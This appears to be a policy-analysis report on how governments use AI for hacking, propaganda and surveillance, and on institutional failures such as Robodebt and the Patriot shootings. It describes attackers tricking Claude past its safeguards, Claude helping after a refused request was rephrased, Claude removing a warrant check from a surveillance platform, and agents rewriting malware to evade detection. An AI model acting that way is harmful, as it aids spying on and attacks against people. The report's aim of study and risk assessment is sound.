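The complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic named no victim or Chinese agency and didn't explain how it knew the state was involved. But it could see what the hackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did, so it is a good source on how the hackers and Claude divided the work and a weaker one on who employed the hackers. LeCun's suspicion is harder to test, though a company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out the passwords that didn't work. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now because later models have done much more in controlled tests, although those tests can't prove what Claude did in 2025.

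### From assistant to operator

For a few months, GTG-1002 looked like an exception. In February 2026, Google reported that state hackers had used its Gemini model at nearly every stage of their attacks, but it found none that had automated a large part of an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. A North Korean group asked Gemini for technical support several days a week, and an Iranian group used it for scouting. That month's edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the benefits as "productivity gains".

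Anthropic's data showed much the same. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 560 had Claude help develop malware, which is part of preparing, but only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for spreading.

By the second half of that year, phishing (tricking people with fake messages) was becoming less common and searching for accounts inside a network more common. The share of users whom Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The score partly measures how much the AI contributed, so the damage didn't necessarily grow by the same amount. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their figures don't separate governments from criminals.

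GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many hacking techniques. It stood out because its software let Claude go from one stage to the next without waiting for instructions.

By September 2026 other groups were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic links one group, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments say belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

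GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, but probably benefited most from using it to stay hidden. Spies normally lose time when security companies learn to recognise their malware, because somebody has to build a new version. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. People still chose the targets.

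The evidence here is better than for GTG-1002, because Anthropic published technical traces and in July Microsoft had described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. The link to the Russian state still rests partly on the group's language, habits and choice of targets, but these fit what other investigators had already published.

A Chinese case in the same report is much harder to classify. Anthropic says the members of GTG-10007 were Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, and that two were undergraduates. One of the two was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations and obtained citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its AI agents kept looking for flaws while the members were away, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible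 previously unknown flaws in a month.

GTG-10007 also collected foreign military documents that would interest a Chinese intelligence service. But Anthropic says the group's members personally intervened only in attacks on victims in China. They might have been contractors, students hoping to impress an employer, or both. The case shows what a small Chinese team can do with AI, but it shouldn't count as an operation by the Chinese state without evidence that a government directed, paid for or knowingly tolerated the work.

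In November, Google announced that its investigators had found what they believe was the first attack that AI carried out without human involvement, from finding the flaw to breaking in. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watched for security updates to popular software, worked out what flaw each update fixed, and attacked computers that did not yet have the update.

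Google didn't attribute that attack to a government. It inferred from comments in the hackers' code that they spoke Russian, and the victims appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites, which could interest either a government or criminals. Google also saw hackers use freely available attack agents against an American aerospace organisation, and found a group linked to China building its own automated system, probably for spying. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that Chinese and North Korean hackers have used AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

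In February, Google had found no state group that had automated much of an attack, but by November it had found one that was building the tools to do so. The state intrusions that Anthropic describes in detail were all espionage, and neither company has published a case of a government using an AI agent to cut off a city's power or destroy a factory.

### What $168 buys

Tests show what hacking AI models can do before anyone reports a government using them for it. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also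 succeeded against a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security and that nobody deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, never succeeded.

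KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. US Cyber Command's first dedicated AI programme had a budget of $5 million, which would pay for nearly 30,000 runs at the median price. A few expensive runs could raise the average cost, but almost any government could afford thousands of runs.

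A run against a simulation isn't worth as much as a run against a ministry, for several reasons.

The range had no security staff looking for intruders. AISI says its results don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do harm in a live network. This limitation matters because spies need above all to stay hidden, and another test suggests that models are improving less at that than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its score for evading detection was 52%, up from 51%.

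AISI also switched off the models' hacking safeguards. A government using the public version would have to trick it into helping, as GTG-1002 tricked Claude. It could instead get a model without the safeguards from a cooperative company, or download an open-weight model, which people can run and alter on their own computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. The safeguards may therefore do more to delay a government than to stop it.

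A configuration error gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

Nobody has measured how much these differences matter. If only one run in 100 worked against real, defended networks, $5 million would still buy about 300 break-ins, at $16,800 each. If one in 10,000 worked, it would buy three, and the failures would probably have alerted many security companies. Computing costs are unlikely to restrain a government in either case, but the risk of being caught might, and so might a shortage of people who can use what the agents steal.

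KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, and warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

OpenAI applies its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can attack many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on them when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy follows many recommended practices but isn't as well defended as a network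 can be. An intelligence agency may be able to protect its own network from today's AI agents, but those agents could still get into a less well-defended hospital, supplier or town council.

### Whether states gain more than small criminals

In February John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told CyberScoop that he expected AI to expand the abilities of small criminal groups more than those of states, on average. A fast AI agent that is easy to detect may be no use to spies who need to stay hidden, but criminals who plan to demand a ransom the next day have less reason to hide.

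Several later cases support him. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist working alone with stolen access to Claude targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. In May, Google found its first case of a criminal exploiting a previously unknown flaw with a tool that Google believes AI helped to develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026).

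Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes states from criminals more than skill does. That seems too strong, because a government can still send a spy into a building, employ people who understand stolen drone plans, and protect its hackers from arrest. GTG-1002 also apparently passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, which an activist working alone couldn't do.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. Small criminals probably gain more in proportion, while a large agency may well gain more in total. Suppose AI lets a lone hacker enter 14 networks a year instead of one, and lets an intelligence agency enter 300 instead of 100. The hacker's total has grown 14-fold and the agency's only threefold, but the agency has gained 200 networks and the hacker 13.

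This weakens the case that government misuse is the greater threat. Easier hacking makes misuse more dangerous, but if thousands of small groups benefit too, governments may be responsible for a smaller share of the danger.

### Attackers and defenders

The same abilities help people find and fix flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He still warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Alexander Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen attacks increase to match the number of flaws found.

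Google's figures look worse. The company counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The two findings are compatible. Hackers more often use stolen passwords or flaws that already have a fix, so a jump in the rarest kind of attack may barely affect the total. One month is also a short period, and investigators may have become better at noticing such attacks.

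Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now because attackers can use it more freely (summarised in Alexander Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His argument is plausible. An attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's computers has lost one target, but if the hospital's own agent crashes them while installing a security update, staff may have to cancel operations. The hospital will therefore want a person to check first.

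Attackers can also learn from an update where the flaw was. The automated system that Google found depended on this. An organisation that installs updates within hours benefits when AI finds more flaws, but one that takes a month may become less safe with each new update. The NCSC now recommends updating systems connected to the internet within hours rather than days.

Attackers therefore seem to have the advantage against slow organisations, and the contest is much closer elsewhere. This could change if defenders learn to trust their agents, or if software makers use the strongest models to remove most flaws before attackers get similar ones.

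### Who was behind it, and what nobody reports

AI has made it harder to work out who carried out an attack. Investigators used to treat great skill as a sign that a government was involved, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. When hackers steal a customer's access to a model, their activity also looks like that customer's.

The language of comments in code is also weak evidence of who wrote it, because anyone can ask a model to write them in Russian. Governments planted false clues long before they had these models. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code meant to look North Korean, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Investigators can still identify a group by patiently comparing targets, servers and stolen material, as they did with GTG-20006.

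A company that sells a model can see things that other investigators can't, such as a hacker's instructions and failed attempts. Anthropic says it sees only the use of Claude, while Google can combine what it sees on Gemini with what its investigators find on victims' computers. Neither can see what a government does with its own model or an open-weight one on its own machines. A competent agency would probably do this to protect its secrets, so the public cases may overrepresent hackers who were careless or wanted a stronger model than they could run themselves.

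The companies also have reasons to publicize some cases over others. Google sells security services, and Anthropic benefits from looking vigilant. They report misuse they stopped, so their reports wouldn't normally include an agency that used a model with the supplier's permission, even if it did the same things as GTG-1002.

Press reports in 2026 said that the NSA, an American spy agency, was using the AI model Mythos, but this use isn't evidence of an attack. The NSA protects American government networks as well as spying on foreign ones, and searching for software flaws helps with both. An agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, or keep it secret and use it against a rival.

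No confirmed public account shows how the NSA used Mythos, or whether the model found anything that the agency's own experts had missed. By contrast, Anthropic has described the targets, stages and number of break-ins in the GTG-1002 case. There is too little evidence to accuse the NSA of hacking anyone with Mythos, but that is a poor reason to think it hasn't. A count of published cases will therefore make American agencies look more restrained than Chinese or Russian ones, whether or not they are.

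## How far AI has helped governments spread propaganda and watch critics

An information operation is an organised and often disguised effort to change what people believe or do. Its organisers have to choose an audience, invent personas to address it, produce the content, spread it and measure the effect. AI has made the first three jobs much cheaper. It has helped less with spreading the content, and it may have made measurement worse.

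Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see how propagandists use their models but cannot follow the material once it is published. As with hacking, their reports cover only the misuse the companies stopped.

### What AI does for a propagandist

Choosing an audience takes data and local knowledge. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform that combined Malaysian census data with millions of voter records. Its customers could target voters in all 222 constituencies on race, religion and royalty.

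AI can invent a persona or imitate a real person. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts. They then used it to talk to the activist's contacts in Iran, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved.

The work AI saves is easiest to see in producing content. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed LKM, but governments can hire firms like it, which makes their involvement easier to deny.

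Spreading the content is harder. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said AI doesn't solve the main problem, which is getting material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). LKM's network had more than 250 fake accounts for posting comments, yet most of its articles drew little response from real readers.

A model can also count views and likes, but these don't show that anybody changed their mind, and many may be fake. The Malaysian platform let its users set how many fake views an account would get. Russian operatives whom OpenAI caught in 2026 used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses, and sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A boss who believes such reports may keep paying for propaganda that doesn't work.

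### How far the propaganda travelled

Investigators often rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its first high-impact ratings to a Russian and an Iranian campaign in October 2026.

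| Operation | Output | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Fake leaks, audio scripts, a false research centre | Official denials; a response from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | National audience, plus Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
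| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake accounts, ghostwritten UN testimony | Several platforms, no confirmed wider effect | 3 |
| LKM's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Little response outside its own network | 2 |

The Russian campaign reached furthest through a trick in Peru. The operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

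AI had little to do with that success, which required a convincing impersonation and a school that believed it. OpenAI said that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the operatives' work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operatives also ran a research centre whose local employees produced much of its material themselves and apparently didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled operations from before AI. The rise in OpenAI's ratings since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that AI has made propaganda more effective.

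AI probably mattered more to the Iranian campaign, which used seven invented journalists to pitch articles to small and medium-sized publications. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the group write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. The group's mass-produced social media comments got few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the group looked like a commercial firm working for a client but couldn't identify the client, so nobody has shown that this was government misuse.

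State broadcasters already have an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for a local radio station, which presented it as the work of local journalists. Anthropic links this person to Politology, an organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly controls. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was connected to the Latin American campaign.

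A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. The editor also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Several outlets repeated the same stories, which made them seem independently confirmed. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's text had about 2,000 views, though the Russian news agency RIA Novosti and other pro-Kremlin publications carried similar material. Sandu's party kept its majority, but nobody knows how people would have voted without the articles.

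Documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more ambitious system. Researchers at Vanderbilt University said in 2025 that GoLaxy had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders. The system would use such profiles to write tailored posts for realistic fake accounts. The researchers said it had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the documents didn't show a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or working on elections. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but they don't show how many people it persuaded.

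### American and allied operations

The best-documented American operation predates ChatGPT. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, that had criticised Russia, China and Iran. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

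Propaganda that reaches few people can still be malicious. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly used at least 300 fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine during the pandemic. The campaign came before modern chatbots, but it could have left people who believed it without protection from a deadly disease.

American special forces have since asked for better tools. The Intercept reported in 2024 that they wanted software to create convincing online personas of people who don't exist. In 2025 it described another plan, to use AI to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". Both reports relied on procurement documents, which don't show whether the military has used such tools.

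Publicly known efforts by American partners have gone further. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for a campaign in which fake accounts, often using text from ChatGPT, urged American lawmakers to support Israel. The ministry denied involvement. The campaign was among the five operations that OpenAI had rated no higher than 2.

Anthropic has high confidence that the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The campaign's operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. If it did, diplomats would have heard testimony that seemed independent but came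 from a party to an argument about Sudan's war.

### What a conversation can do

Most of these operations used articles, posts or broadcasts, but the strongest experimental evidence is about conversations with a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

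The average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, but this made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, 29.7% of checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. People seemed to respond to the number of claims, and the extra mistakes were probably a by-product.

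Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point, so profiles like GoLaxy's may not make messages much more persuasive, though they could still help a government decide whom to approach. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A government could therefore get much of the persuasive effect without a frontier model or a company's permission.

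Chatbots shift voters less when the choice is between candidates they already know well. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters toward her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted opposition voters by about 10 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were in 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win £1,000. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

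Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From a paid study to a feed

The participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 experiments, they typically talked for 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post in a second, and a short comment from a fake account lacks the advantage AI gets from long, rapid replies. Even among paid participants, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

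Suppose a million people see a fake account's posts and one in 1,000 of them has a long conversation with it. If each conversation moves a person by 12.9 points, the average opinion of the million moves by about 0.013 points. If the effect fades as it did in the study, the average change ten months later is about 0.002 points.

This arithmetic could be misleading if people talk to the same chatbot every day, because nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A propagandist may also need to convince only a few important people, such as the editors who published the Iranian articles. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but treats its influence on public opinion as an open question.

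A government could bypass social media by influencing the chatbots that people already consult. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, seems to be trying this. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracts few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for the software that collects training data and search results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

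Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower rate in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of the answers. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk them. These references appeared mainly in answers to obscure questions that reliable outlets had written little about. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was already spreading, so its figure reflects the worst cases more than everyday questions. Russia may still influence chatbots' answers about local stories that nobody else covers.

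A government with power over a chatbot's maker can shape the chatbot's answers, which is much easier than inventing personas. China can shape millions of answers because its rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

### Watching critics

Unlike propaganda, surveillance doesn't have to reach an audience to work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design and program Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards. An officer can enter a phone number and get a dossier written by a language model. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from that part of the system. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this didn't stop the platform, which runs on local computers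 with other models.

In China, AI is replacing analysts. Anthropic describes a religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams but now uses one office and an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders and Tibetan Buddhists, and each dossier had a place for facts officials could use as leverage. Another user, linked to a police academy, got Claude to help name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude first refused to write the report but complied when the user rephrased the request. A local security bureau asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

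The same officials may also run propaganda. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that the police were making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

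Anthropic found two units linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. Both units fed data into a case management system whose files listed a person's beliefs and criminal record and had a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it often helped with the software.

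Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect cheap AI labour to let governments watch far more people. If they are right, Klein's description may understate the danger.

Democracies also use AI to look for people whose opinions they dislike. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use it to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. It isn't clear how much AI helped to identify students. At a trial that July, a Homeland Security official testified that most of the names the department's investigators reviewed came from Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that publishes profiles of activists.

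### Harm without persuasion

Propaganda fails if its audience ignores it, but surveillance can do harm as soon as one official acts on a file, even an inaccurate one. If a model wrongly flags a journalist as a militant, the police may arrest the journalist, and other people may stop speaking in public for fear of the same treatment.

Anthropic's cases show what governments intended and what they could build, but none of the cases links a particular arrest to Claude's work. For example, Human Rights Watch has documented the detention and abduction of government critics in Mali, but it hasn't shown that Lakana 360 helped find them.

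Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 describe a policing platform in Xinjiang that combined data about residents and flagged people as suspicious. In one week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and criminally detained another 706, together about two thirds of those flagged. Human Rights Watch examined an app connected to the platform and found that many of its rules were quite simple, so it is hard to say how much of this harm depended on AI.

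*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, more clearly isolates the effect of facial recognition. Chinese localities bought more of the technology after unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more of it. The evidence is indirect, since the police may have introduced other measures at the same time, but it concerns actual protests. No comparable study shows that a government's AI propaganda has changed an election result.

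## Whether incompetent institutions make AI more dangerous

Governments deliberately hack, spread propaganda and watch their critics. Another worry is that a government that means no great harm could cause a catastrophe by buying and running AI badly. On this view, agencies buy systems that nobody on their staff can evaluate, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding the faults. Staff trust the system over their own judgement, especially when their leaders reward speed. Hardly anyone is held responsible when a system fails, so the next project repeats the mistakes.

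Such a catastrophe would be an accident, so the argument gives people who fear accidents a reason to scrutinize even well-meaning governments. Official inquiries have documented most of the argument's steps, but few of the cases involve machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules people wrote.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down incoming missiles, fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three airmen. Patriot's software, which sorted objects on the radar by fixed rules rather than machine learning, mistook both aircraft for missiles.

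The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets.

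Operators deferred to the software, but those who doubted it also had little other information to check it against. The electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had poor links to other radars. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

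The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because no enemy missile did any damage. The Board's full report is classified, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

Experiments also show that people can become less careful when a machine helps them. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated cockpit an automated aid that occasionally failed to report a problem. Those volunteers missed 41% of the unreported problems, even though the problems showed on their instruments, while volunteers without the aid missed 3%.

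### Two welfare scandals

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It used no machine learning and simply divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second. The scheme assigned the student A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student had earned nothing, and so produced a false debt.

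The royal commission that investigated Robodebt called it "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law. Some officials had therefore evaluated the system correctly before it began, so the problem wasn't that nobody could. Anyone who understood the advice and still went ahead knowingly accepted some of the harm, and that part of the scheme was misuse.

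The scheme kept going because rulings against it stayed secret. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that such debts had no legal basis, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department didn't appeal to the higher level, where the decisions would have been published, so most people with similar debts never heard of the rulings.

The government eventually agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.8 billion in debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation and, in 2025, another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore that cost. The civil servant who headed the department when the scheme began later ran the foreign ministry. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the civil service code 97 times, but those still employed received only reprimands, fines or demotions.

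The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning model, which the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

People did much of the damage, however. Officials often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, and tens of thousands of parents got into debt. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, an unusually severe consequence for failure, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later.

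### Who can test what governments buy

More recent audits suggest that many agencies still lack staff who can evaluate AI. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 entries in the register where they are supposed to describe their algorithms.

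US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office in May 2025. But the Pentagon does test some of its AI. According to Air Force Times, data from 2024 showed that Maven, the targeting software, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather. Maven has probably improved since, but the figures show that the army knew about the software's limits and kept expanding its use.

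Governments can also test a system and reject it. Amsterdam built a model to flag suspicious welfare applications and tried to remove its bias against migrants. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the city abandoned the model because it showed bias against other groups in a trial on real applications. Officials were unusually careful because of the Dutch scandal.

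### NotPetya

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. NotPetya used no AI, but it copied itself automatically from one computer to the next and made their data unusable. It reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and hospitals in Pennsylvania. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

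Russia denies responsibility and has never published an inquiry, so the closest thing to an official account is a 2020 American indictment of six Russian officers. According to the indictment, three of the victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. The officers are unlikely to stand trial while they stay in Russia.

The NotPetya attack on Ukraine was misuse, but it is less clear whether the damage elsewhere was misuse or an accident. The malware also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the attackers didn't fully control where it spread, but they may equally have foreseen the spread and not cared. The case is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, but much better evidence that one agency's secret operation can harm people all over the world. ECHOTRIBBLE's self-copying agents would carry a similar risk.

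### The inquiry into the Minab school strike

The American strike on the school in Minab tests more of the argument than any other recent case, because its planners used Maven and it killed many people. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also reports at least 157 deaths. Early reports put the number above 170.

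The mistake predates the war. An outdoor play area at the site was visible on Google Earth by 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building was no longer a naval facility, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

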